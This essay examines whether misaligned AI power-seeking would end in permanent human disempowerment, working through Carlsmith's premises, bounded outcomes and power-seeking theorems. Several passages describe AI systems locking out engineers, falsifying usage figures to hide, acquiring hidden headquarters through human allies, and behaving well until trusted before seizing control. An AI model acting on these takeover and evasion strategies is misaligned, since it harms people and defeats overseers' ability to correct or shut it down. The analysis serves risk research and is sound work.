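# Would AI power-seeking stop short of total human disempowerment? Bounded, failed and reversible outcomes

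## The step from large-scale harm to permanent disempowerment

A misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues objectives its developers or users did not intend. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep resources, access, influence or freedom from interference. A well-known argument holds that capable misaligned systems will seek power, humans will fail to stop them, and the result will be human disempowerment. Disempowerment here means that nearly all humans permanently lose the ability to shape what happens to them and the world. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this argument the Problem of Power-Seeking and treat it as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI. One objection accepts that AI systems may well try to take power but disputes that this would lead to disempowerment, because most attempts would stay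 local, stop at modest gains, fail visibly or prove reversible.

Joseph Carlsmith's version of the argument, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), shows most clearly where this objection applies. Carlsmith, who wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, separates misalignment from incompetence. An incompetent employee might give a bad presentation, but misaligned behaviour is more like stealing from the firm, which an employee may do very well. Not all misaligned behaviour involves seeking power. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but it is not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted when the operators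 took back the grid.

Carlsmith expects AI systems with the wrong goals to seek power, because power is useful for almost any objective. Money, computing resources and not being switched off would help a system route electricity to one town, and would help with most other tasks too. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith treats it as an empirical claim that could turn out false, since a system might plan cleverly for the wrong goal and never consider plans that involve seizing anything. He gives a small example in its favour, in which OpenAI trained simulated players at hide and seek and rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to grab and lock up the blocks and ramps that the seekers could have used.

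Power-seeking also makes harm harder to undo because a capable system that seeks power works against the people trying to stop it, unlike a crashed plane or spreading nuclear contamination. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) studies power-seeking systems in particular because a system that resists is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Correction means that humans notice unauthorised power-seeking and stop it or undo its gains. This may be trivial, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, if the system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. In the hard case, people would have to stop the spread (containment), remove every running copy (eradication) and recover what the system took (reversal), and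 they could manage one of these without the others.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument covers the years up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. (1) It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans (65%). (2) There will be strong incentives to build them (80%). (3) It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build systems that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%). (4) Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). (5) Some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity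 (40%). (6) That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (95%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 5% chance that all six premises are true.

The objection applies to the step between premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022, calls the scaling to full disempowerment "an extra step". Shorter versions of the argument tend not to state this step separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023), for instance, goes from capable systems to misaligned goals to power-seeking, and then directly to disempowerment, with no separate stage at which the damage is enormous but humans are still in charge.

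Premise 4 supplies that stage, but its threshold of $1 trillion in damage is lower than it sounds. Carlsmith compares it with about six Hurricane Katrinas. He cites estimates that Chernobyl cost about $770 billion and that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Humanity has therefore already come through at least one disaster well beyond this threshold without losing control of its future, although a virus can't plan as an AI system might. Damage is also an imperfect guide to power, since an AI system could cause a great deal of it in a failed bid for control, while another could gain a lot of influence without causing any.

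### Why 40%

Carlsmith does not think it "at all a foregone conclusion" that power-seeking that does trillion-dollar damage would grow into disempowerment, especially if AI capabilities improve gradually. A system that seeks power may be far from able to get it. Even one that outperforms the best individual humans might lose to large organisations with good technology. It may need chips, laboratories, factories or human labour, and big projects are hard to hide. The humans opposing it would have better defences than those of 2021, including AI systems that behave as intended, and it might have other misaligned systems as rivals. People would also react to each serious failure. Carlsmith imagines product recalls, new laws, international agreements and, after a bad enough scare, coordinated bans that would have seemed out of the question before. He notes that countries such as the United States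 built less nuclear power after nuclear accidents, and that humans have so far held back from cloning themselves.

The first reason on the other side is that the 40% assumes premise 4 has already come true. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots, visible and survivable failures that give people evidence of a larger danger, before any trillion-dollar failure. If premise 4 has come true anyway, people have already had those warnings and have not done enough about them. Carlsmith writes that in this world "things are looking dire". A forecaster estimating premise 5 would therefore be wrong to picture today's institutions, which are alert and not yet beaten.

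He adds several ways correction could keep failing. Capabilities might grow so fast, with AI systems doing much of the development work, that there is no time to learn from one failure before the next. Developers might correct a system's behaviour without changing its objective, so that a system penalised for lying learns to avoid only the lies that people detect. Safer systems may cost more or perform worse, which gives the least careful developers an advantage. Some misaligned systems might behave well for years after deployment because a bid for power is not yet worth the risk, then make one once other systems have thrown society into disorder. Except for very rapid capability growth, these are mainly reasons to expect that AI systems would keep trying to seize power and that humans would fall behind. They do not show how any single seizure would grow from a trillion dollars of damage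 to permanent human disempowerment.

There is little direct evidence on this question, so the 40% is a considered judgement and not a measurement. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 recent studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence from systems available up to mid-2025, and they state explicitly that it is not a probability. Such studies help show whether AI systems would try to gain power and whether they have some of the skills to do so. However, the studies did not test a whole society's defences, and Uuk and colleagues did not model how the properties would work in combination.

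### Three demanding words

Because premise 5 is about power-seeking "in aggregate", it can be true without any single AI system taking over the world. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have lost control of their fate to humans even though no one human or institution rules the earth. Many AI systems could leave humans in a similar position while competing with one another and perhaps never coordinating. Showing that one attempt was contained, or that any given attempt would probably fail, therefore does not refute the premise. But failed attempts can add up to permanent disempowerment only if they have lasting effects, such as hidden copies, stolen money or a weaker government. Even a thousand attempts would add up to very little if each ended with every copy deleted and every asset returned.

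"Permanently" rules out any loss from which people recover. Suppose AI systems controlled most of the world's governments for ten years and humans then won them back. It would be among the worst things that ever happened, but premise 5 would still be false. The premise is also hard to confirm, because in the second year of those ten nobody could be certain whether the loss was permanent.

"Nearly all" excludes regional losses. An AI system's permanent takeover of one country would not count unless it led to a wider takeover.

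### Four ways to stop short

An "episode" here means one connected attempt by one or more AI systems to gain power without authorisation. A bounded outcome is an episode, or a series of them, that ends short of disempowerment, which can happen in four ways.

AI power-seeking may stay local. For example, an AI system that manages a port could lock out its human managers and run the cranes and contracts for its own ends, but never gain control of anything outside the port.

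AI power-seeking may be self-limited, meaning that the system could take more but does not. For example, an AI research assistant might hijack a university's computers over a weekend to finish one long calculation, then stop once it has the answer. Its goal is satiable, because beyond some amount, more resources add little or nothing. A satisficing system, which pursues its goal only until the result is "good enough", might stop for a similar reason.

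An AI's attempt to gain power may visibly fail. For example, a bookkeeping agent might try to move a client's money to an account it has opened for itself, but the bank blocks the transfer and the firm later finds the attempt in the log.

Humans may also reverse an AI seizure of power. For example, a group of AI agents might seize the control systems of a regional electricity company and hold them for three weeks, until engineers shut the agents down, rebuild the systems from clean backups and return the grid to the company.

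Real episodes could mix these outcomes, since people might well retake the port. The distinction still matters, because the port system is left in control of the port, and the research assistant is left running with the same objectives and perhaps another calculation to do. These two cases stay bounded only if the systems don't expand further. Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable in a system with long-term goals, because it would still have both the incentive and the opportunity to gain more. The bookkeeping agent and the electricity company are safer examples for the objector, provided that nobody missed a copy of the system.

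### What the 2021 figures imply

Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives about a 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar harm (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65). Premise 5 then splits that 13.5% into cases where the harm leads to permanent disempowerment and cases where it doesn't.

| Result by 2070 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale harm from misaligned power-seeking | premises 1 to 4 | 13.5% |
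| Harm that scales to disempowerment | 13.5% × 0.40 | 5.4% |
| Harm that stays bounded | 13.5% × 0.60 | 8.1% |

Carlsmith put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 40%, even if AI power-seeking had already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, so he thought a bounded outcome was more likely. Critics who say that power-seeking would probably stop short of disempowerment therefore agree with him. To disagree, they would have to dispute the size of the 40% or an earlier premise.

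The 8.1% also leaves out many bounded outcomes. The port, the calculation and the blocked transfer would each cause far less than a trillion dollars of damage, so on their own they would not make premise 4 true. The same arithmetic gives a 7.3% chance that premises 1 to 3 hold and premise 4 fails, but that figure combines minor episodes with futures in which no deployed system seeks power at all. The cut-off date can also make the 8.1% include outcomes that do not stay bounded. An AI system that held one country in 2070 and the rest of the world in 2090 would count as bounded.

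These numbers are Carlsmith's own estimates, which he calls subjective and highly unstable. When he put low and high values into all the premises, the overall result ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering at the time. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises, so we cannot update the split between 5.4% and 8.1%. More pessimism about the early premises would have raised the probabilities of both bounded and catastrophic outcomes, while more pessimism about premise 5 would have lowered the probability of a bounded one.

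### Likelier does not mean tolerable

People who expect power-seeking to stop short often claim both that bounded outcomes are more likely than disempowerment and that humanity could live with them. The figures above are somewhat relevant to how likely bounded outcomes are, but not to whether humanity could live with them.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives some idea of what might fall in the middle of the range. It sorts events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation", such as the bookkeeping agent's, does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and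 permanent, as with human extinction. The researchers reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Eight of these end short of extinction, including two engineered pandemics and a large-scale war. The lowest estimate among the 12 is about $30 billion.

The economic estimates are rough. Stix and colleagues also used the same estimate for persistence as for severity, so their graph cannot distinguish a short disaster from a milder one that nobody can stop. This matters because the objection is largely about reversibility. Official definitions of loss of control also differ on whether it can be reversed. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could cover a lapse that someone fixes the same afternoon. The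 International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Two people can therefore agree that loss of control is likely, or tolerable, when one means a coding agent that wiped a company's database and the other means something close to the end of human self-government.

Lowering the 40% also doesn't reduce the probability of the harm in premise 4. It only moves probability from the second row of the table to the third. Someone who put premise 5 at zero but accepted the rest of Carlsmith's 2021 figures would still estimate a 13.5% chance that, by 2070, AI systems will do more than a trillion dollars of damage in attempts to gain power.

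## Arguments about scope: what keeps a seizure of power local and what spreads it

An AI system that has locked the managers out of one port controls some cranes, some contracts and perhaps a bank account. To gain power elsewhere, it has to turn these into something it can use outside the port. Carlsmith describes the main ways a system might do this.

Each of his mechanisms has an obvious obstacle:

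| Mechanism | What would spread power | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gains | The system improves itself or trains a stronger successor | Training takes computing power, data, and trial and error, some of it in the physical world |
| Secrecy | It hides behind a shell company or poses as a human | Banks, laboratories and governments watch for intruders, and a factory is hard to hide |
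| Computing | It hacks, rents or buys machines, then runs more copies of itself | Paying customers want the same machines, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars |
| Money | It steals, invests, or sells goods and services | It may start with little, and it faces competitors and fraud checks |
| Automated infrastructure | It takes over vehicles, factories or weapons that run without operators | Much of the world's machinery still needs human hands |
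| Human labour | It pays, persuades, deceives or blackmails people | People can refuse, talk to a journalist or go to the police |
| Social influence | It sways public debate, lobbies against oversight or backs a useful politician | Opponents campaign too, and exposure could turn the public against it |
| Coordination among copies | Copies share information and work together better than human groups do | People can monitor or cut the connections between them |

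The mechanisms matter most in combination. An AI system could use money to rent computers, run more copies of itself on them, and use the copies to earn more money. It could do this without a body, from one building, while dealing with customers on every continent. It wouldn't even have to break the law because, as Carlsmith points out, a system might gain most of its power by selling things people want.

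Becoming independent of people is much harder, because a system needs chips, electricity, spare parts and robots that can make more robots, and it currently needs people's cooperation to get most of these. A system can therefore have money and copies all over the world and still rely on people who could switch it off, unless it can deceive, pay or frighten them.

### Starting, scaling up and reaching everyone

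*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone. The paper calls the defences at these stages prevention, response and resilience. Let *c* be the probability that a danger gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, so halving any one of the three halves *p*.

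The middle stage matters most for whether a seizure of power stays local. Some dangers, such as an asteroid strike, are already global when people can first react. Others grow enormously in one or two steps, as when a few officers start a nuclear war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this leverage. A cascade, such as an epidemic, grows through many moderate steps, which gives people more chances to intervene, although an early response to exponential growth does far more than a late one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expected automation to create more openings for cascades, because larger systems would run with no human in the loop.

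Their analysis is about extinction, and the last stage is different for disempowerment. Isolated peoples, submarine crews and well-stocked shelters make it hard to kill everyone but do little to prevent disempowerment, since a crew that survives at sea controls only its submarine. Protection at this stage comes from whatever people can still run without the AI system, such as farms, power stations, courts and armies.

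Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 roughly corresponds to *g* × *e*. One forecaster could reach 40% by giving an 80% chance that the seizure goes global and a 50% chance that humans then lose permanently. Another could reach it by giving a 50% chance that people fail to stop the seizure from spreading and an 80% chance that a global seizure would be permanent. The two would agree on the overall risk but disagree about whether people are more likely to contain a seizure or to reverse a global one.

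### One cloud region

Suppose a cloud company uses an AI agent to schedule jobs and repair servers in one region, a group of neighbouring data centres where it rents out computing power. The agent gives itself administrator rights and locks out the engineers, so prevention has failed. It now controls many fast chips and the customers' data, and it can cut off any bank or hospital that runs its systems there. The company still controls its other regions, the cables between them and the electricity supply. If the engineers notice on the first day, they can disconnect the region and move customers elsewhere, limiting the harm to perhaps a week of serious disruption.

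The agent could spread by leverage if the same administrator password worked in every region, or if the company built its software updates in the captured region. It could spread by cascade if it found passwords in customers' files, used them to enter those customers' networks, and then did the same to their suppliers. Separate passwords for each region would block the leverage. To stop the cascade, the company would mostly need to notice it quickly, because disconnecting the region wouldn't stop copies that had already left.

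The response also needs tools that still work. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. Similarly, a company that kept its alarms and recovery software in the captured region could lose them just when it needed them. A more patient agent would keep serving customers without locking anyone out, falsify the usage figures and use the spare capacity, so the response might not begin for months.

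Even if the agent captured every region of every cloud company, it would not have disempowered humanity, because people could still cut the power to the data centres. They would hesitate if food deliveries, payments and hospitals all depended on those data centres, and they might be unable to do it if AI systems also ran the grid. Whether the seizure of power affects everyone therefore depends more on how much of ordinary life relies on the servers than on how firmly the agent controls them.

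### Catastrophe without domination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for enough superiority over all rivals to dominate the world completely. The agent in the cloud region has no such advantage. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that looking only for decisive advantage misses a lot of danger. He defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning a risk of serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths.

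An AI system would not need to outperform humans at everything to have a major strategic advantage. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* concentrates on three abilities that could be enough: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good a system would have to be depends on the defences, so the same skill at designing viruses is less dangerous in a world that makes vaccines quickly. Someone with authority over a nuclear arsenal needs only ordinary human intelligence to have such an advantage. The chapter adds that abilities like these could emerge at any point between today's narrow AI and superintelligence.

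Harm often spreads further than control. An engineered virus could reach every continent without giving its maker power over any of them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that he thinks a bioweapon would be one of the worst strategies for an AI system that wants to take over, unless the weapon were far deadlier than any known pandemic. It would enrage people without defeating them, and they could respond by trusting AI systems less or shutting them off.

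Arguments for locality are therefore mostly reasons to doubt that an AI would gain a decisive advantage, and much weaker reasons to doubt that it would gain a major one. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many weak AI systems make poor bids for power because each expects a stronger rival to appear, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Under the definitions used here, that outcome is bounded even though at least ten million people die.

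### Why a seizure might stay local

An AI system that seizes power would not be the only AI. Carlsmith expects some of the AI on the human side to be specialised tools that make no plans. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In their scenario, superhuman AI leads to either utopia or annihilation by 2030. Buterin considers takeover by biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, and concludes that its success is "far from a slam dunk", largely because he expects defensive technology to improve as well.

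A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, objects that AI systems would also be building the defences. In the scenario, all the best systems belong to one alliance, so they could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor one. So Buterin's argument needs a world with several independent groups of advanced AI systems, at least one of which works for humans. This seems right, and it means we shouldn't rely much on AI defenders until we know whether they would really defend us.

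Physical bottlenecks limit a power-seeking AI system whichever side other AI systems take. A system that designs a better chip still needs a factory to make it, and a system that designs a new weapon still needs materials, machine tools and tests. Carlsmith also notes that the world's infrastructure suits humans best. But these bottlenecks mainly delay the system, and they delay it less if it can hire people to do the physical work. They disappear as robots take over that work.

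Rival AI systems could keep each other in check. Two systems with different goals might each prefer human government to rule by the other, and one might report the other's hidden servers. Karnofsky guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be problems of coordination, particularly between AI systems at different companies. However, rivalry only limits how much any one system controls. If five systems each seized a fifth of the world's industry, every seizure would be local, but humans would have lost control of all of it.

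### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky argues against the view that a seizure of power would stay local in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He sets aside why AI systems would attack and assumes that systems with roughly human skills coordinate to overthrow humanity. He argues that they could win through their numbers, without being much cleverer than people.

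Many copies of an AI system could run at once because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more machines.

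The number of copies depends heavily on the ratio between the computation used for training and the computation needed to run each copy. With a thousandth of the training computation and the same running requirements, there would be about 300,000 copies, comparable to the workforce of a large company rather than the population of a large country. The 300 million copies would also start out on their developer's computers, where people know about them and can turn them off.

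Karnofsky accepts that the off switch would make things harder for AI systems, but expects a large population of them to find a "headquarters" where nobody could shut them down. Human allies could rent the site so that it officially belonged to people and the authorities had no reason to investigate. The systems could also stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of normal work, like the patient agent in the cloud region. If they already operated military drones, they could defend some land or make a deal with a government. The site could then grow until the likely losses from attacking it seemed too great, as they do now for many small countries.

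Karnofsky's scenario answers the locality objection because every AI headquarters would look like a bounded outcome until it had grown too strong to attack. He calls the details "necessarily speculative". At each step, someone such as a landlord or the electricity company could notice, but the systems could try many sites and need only one to succeed.

He gives little weight to a balance of power between companies or governments that all have AI. He thinks the total number and resources of the AI systems, compared with those of humans, matter instead. That follows if nearly all the systems take the same side, as he assumes. If only a tenth turned against people, the other nine-tenths would be a formidable force against them. The dispute about scope is therefore largely about how many systems would turn against people at about the same time.

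### One flaw in many systems

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a flaw in one copy is in all of them. Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance of seizing the firm's systems in a given year. On average, ten firms a year lose control, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, it is almost impossible for even 50 firms to lose control in the same year. But if the agents share a flaw that makes either all of them or none of them seize control in a given year, all 1,000 firms lose control in one year in 100, and none do in the other 99.

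If systems fail at ten firms out of a thousand, the damage can stay local because the other 990 still have working systems and engineers to lend. That help disappears if all thousand fail at once. In the cloud example, moving customers to another region works only if the agent there is behaving, and it may well be the same agent. The AI system that watches for intruders could also be a copy of it.

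Different models may share flaws if their developers train them in similar ways. Carlsmith says the human position would be "tenuous" if almost all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and drove most scientific, technological and economic growth, however gradually this came about.

Systems can fail at the same time without cooperating, and the 1,000 agents might spend much of their effort fighting over the same computers. A shared flaw also helps defenders, because a test that reveals it in one copy reveals it in every copy, and a developer that hosts the model can withdraw them all in an afternoon. This works if the test comes before the failure and the firms can manage without the model for a while.

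### The economy in late 2026

Karnofsky imagines AI systems throughout the economy, many of them operating robots and weapons. The economy of October 2026 is only partly like this. AI agents write a good deal of software and do a growing amount of office work, but people still repair the power lines, drive most of the lorries and staff the chip factories. An AI system that captured every data centre today would soon need human electricians to keep them running. These physical bottlenecks are a strong reason to expect that a seizure of power this year would fall short of permanent control.

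Correlated failure needs much less automation. A few companies supply the leading models to a very large number of customers, so the same flaw can already be present in banks, software firms and government offices, and it could do great damage in all of them at once without robots. For now, the case for locality is a much better reason to rule out lasting domination than to rule out simultaneous harm in many places.

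Physical bottlenecks also protect only against systems that act now. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky suggested that the best strategy for a misaligned AI system might be to do "absolutely nothing" for as long as possible. It would be helpful and honest while people handed it more and more of the economy, and would try to seize power only when it was writing everyone's code and running almost everything. The main risk to this strategy would be that a newer model with different goals might replace it first.

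## Arguments about goals: whether a misaligned AI would settle for limited power

Karnofsky's patient AI system waits until it can take almost everything, which makes sense only if it wants almost everything. Many goals require far less power. An AI system that wants to finish one calculation, or to run one port in a particular way, could do so and leave the rest of the world alone. If most misaligned systems have goals like these, they might usually take only as much power as they need.

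### Five limits on appetite

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds these up. A maximiser always picks the action with the highest total. Let *x* be the resources an AI system ends up with. If its utility is simply *U*(*x*) = *x*, it always wants more. A goal can limit this appetite in five ways:

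| Limit | Rule or utility function | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Accept any option with an expected utility of at least *t* | The search ends once something is good enough |
| Satiable utility | *U*(*x*) = min(*x*, *k*) | Resources beyond *k* add nothing |
| Risk aversion | *U*(*x*) = √*x* | Each extra unit adds less, so long shots are less attractive |
| Short time horizon | Add up utility until time *T* and ignore everything later | Plans that pay off after *T* are worthless |
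| Restriction to one domain | *U* depends only on the state of one place or task | Power elsewhere has no value in itself |

A satisficer and an agent with satiable utility can accept very different gambles. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong imagines a satisficer that wants an expected nine paperclips. It is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A commenter pointed out that this agent would also accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. An agent with the satiable utility min(*x*, 9) would consider that gamble almost worthless and make nine paperclips instead. Satisficing alone is therefore weak protection, because it permits a reckless bid for power if the prize is big enough.

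A risk-averse AI system needs better odds before it will gamble for more resources, but it still prefers more to less. Suppose it has 100 units and could stake them all for a chance at 10,000. If its utility function is *U*(*x*) = *x*, it would gamble if its chance of winning were above 1%. If *U*(*x*) = √*x*, keeping its 100 units gives a utility of 10 and winning gives 100, so it would need a chance above 10%.

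An AI system that cares about nothing after its current task has no reason to spend years earning people's trust. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether AI systems might perform well in training to gain power later, and suggests that training them on shorter tasks may reduce this risk. But he warns that a system that wants only a high reward on its current task might still try to escape or take over to get it, especially if the task is long.

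Restricting a goal to one domain doesn't restrict where the AI system gets its resources. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that divides the universe into regions. An agent in this model prefers to drain resources from regions it is indifferent to if it can use them better elsewhere. So a system whose goal concerns only a port might take the neighbouring city's electricity. A rule against acting outside the port would protect the city.

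### The price of power

Thorstad objects to a different step in the argument. Even if power would help an AI system achieve its goals, the system might not be willing to cause a catastrophe to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
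- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for existential risk needs the last claim, which Thorstad thinks its defenders have not established. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He would like his monthly salary, but he does not want to rule the world. None of the five limits explains this restraint, since a person could have an endless use for money and still refuse to rob anyone.

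Thorstad answers the objection that a misaligned AI system might not share these scruples by arguing that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to overthrow a government. A system would need a much more serious flaw to want to disempower humanity. It might give far too little weight to the harm, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting", or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm, which he calls "rapid swamping".

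Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such examples involve systems much simpler than language models, and that a language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

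This shows that the model could recognise the harm, but it is weak evidence about how a more capable system would act with real power. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell us. A system could also know that something is wrong without caring about it. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad makes the same distinction and argues that anyone who expects superintelligent systems not to care must explain why.

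Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also stronger than Carlsmith's argument requires. His premises 4 and 5 need only some deployed systems that together take enough power to disempower humanity, even if each wants only a modest amount. Thorstad could answer that we then need a specific reason to expect such systems, because the general usefulness of power doesn't provide one. That answer seems right. His objection defeats the inference from "power is useful" to "AI systems will take over", but it gives no reason to think a particular misaligned system would stop short of taking over.

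### Why a satisficer might want more

Armstrong argues that even an AI system built to settle for "good enough" might not stay that way. He compares two agents with the same utility function *U*, one a maximiser and the other a satisficer. The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected *U*, and the satisficer sometimes doesn't, so:

E[*U* if a maximiser exists] ≥ E[*U* if a satisficer exists]

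A satisficer might need a complicated plan to reach its target but be able to rewrite its own code easily. The easiest way to reach the target may then be to turn itself into a maximiser, which would find the plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their programming very reliably rules out this kind of self-modification.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down he gives her ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect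 (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9, so Sally has to become one before the toss to meet her target.

Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. One suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and could end in defeat. Armstrong's argument assumes that the agent can rewrite itself or build another agent, that this is easier than reaching the target directly, and that nobody punishes it for becoming a maximiser. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make an expected quantity equal to a target, rather than equal to or above it. Such an agent would have less reason to become a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the target.

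Satiable utility avoids this problem, but an agent with satiable utility is already a maximiser. Once it has enough paperclips, it may never stop wanting to be surer of that. Armstrong mentions that it might obsessively count the ones it has. Suppose its utility is 1 if it has at least nine paperclips and 0 otherwise, and it is 99% sure that it has nine. It could raise this to 99.9% with spare paperclips, better cameras and guards on the door, and its goal gives it no reason to stop there.

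But trying to become more certain also carries risk. If there were a 1% chance that people would catch the agent hiring guards and confiscate everything, its overall chance of keeping nine paperclips would be 0.99 × 0.999, or about 98.9%, which is slightly worse than if it did nothing. The desire for certainty therefore leads to a large seizure of power only if the AI system can take more power at very little risk, or if it is far from certain to begin with.

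### Counting goals

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt that satisficing would help. It calls a way of making decisions retargetable if changing an input, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Its example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right, survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple.

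Suppose an agent can either die or survive and get one of two fruits, and these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible arrangements, and one of the fruits does in the other four. An agent that maximises utility would therefore survive in twice as many arrangements as it would die in, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

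A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 also survives two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six arrangements, just like the maximiser. When death is worth 10 or 5, exactly one fruit is also good enough, so the satisficer survives half the time. When death is worth 0, it always survives.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem generalises the counting. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes. Suppose that for every input that makes the system favour *A*, there are *n* rearrangements that make it favour *B*, with no overlap between the rearrangements of different inputs. Then, among all the rearrangements of any input, at least *n* times as many make the system favour *B* as make it favour *A*. For the maximising Pac-Man, *n* is 2. Turner's forum post about the paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, lists satisficers, as he formalises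 them, among the agents the result covers. He also calls the earlier focus on optimal behaviour a "red herring" for alignment.

Turner and Tadepalli expect this tendency to grow with capability. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, a learning algorithm that never gets out of the first room will stay there whatever its designers reward. An algorithm that can explore the whole level can pursue rewards in many rooms, and most of the possible final screens require it to leave the first one. They speculate that sufficiently capable AI systems will be retargetable towards outcomes that require power in the real world. They also say their results don't apply to decisions that nobody can retarget, and are less worrying if retargeting changes only a system's immediate actions, not the outcomes it brings about.

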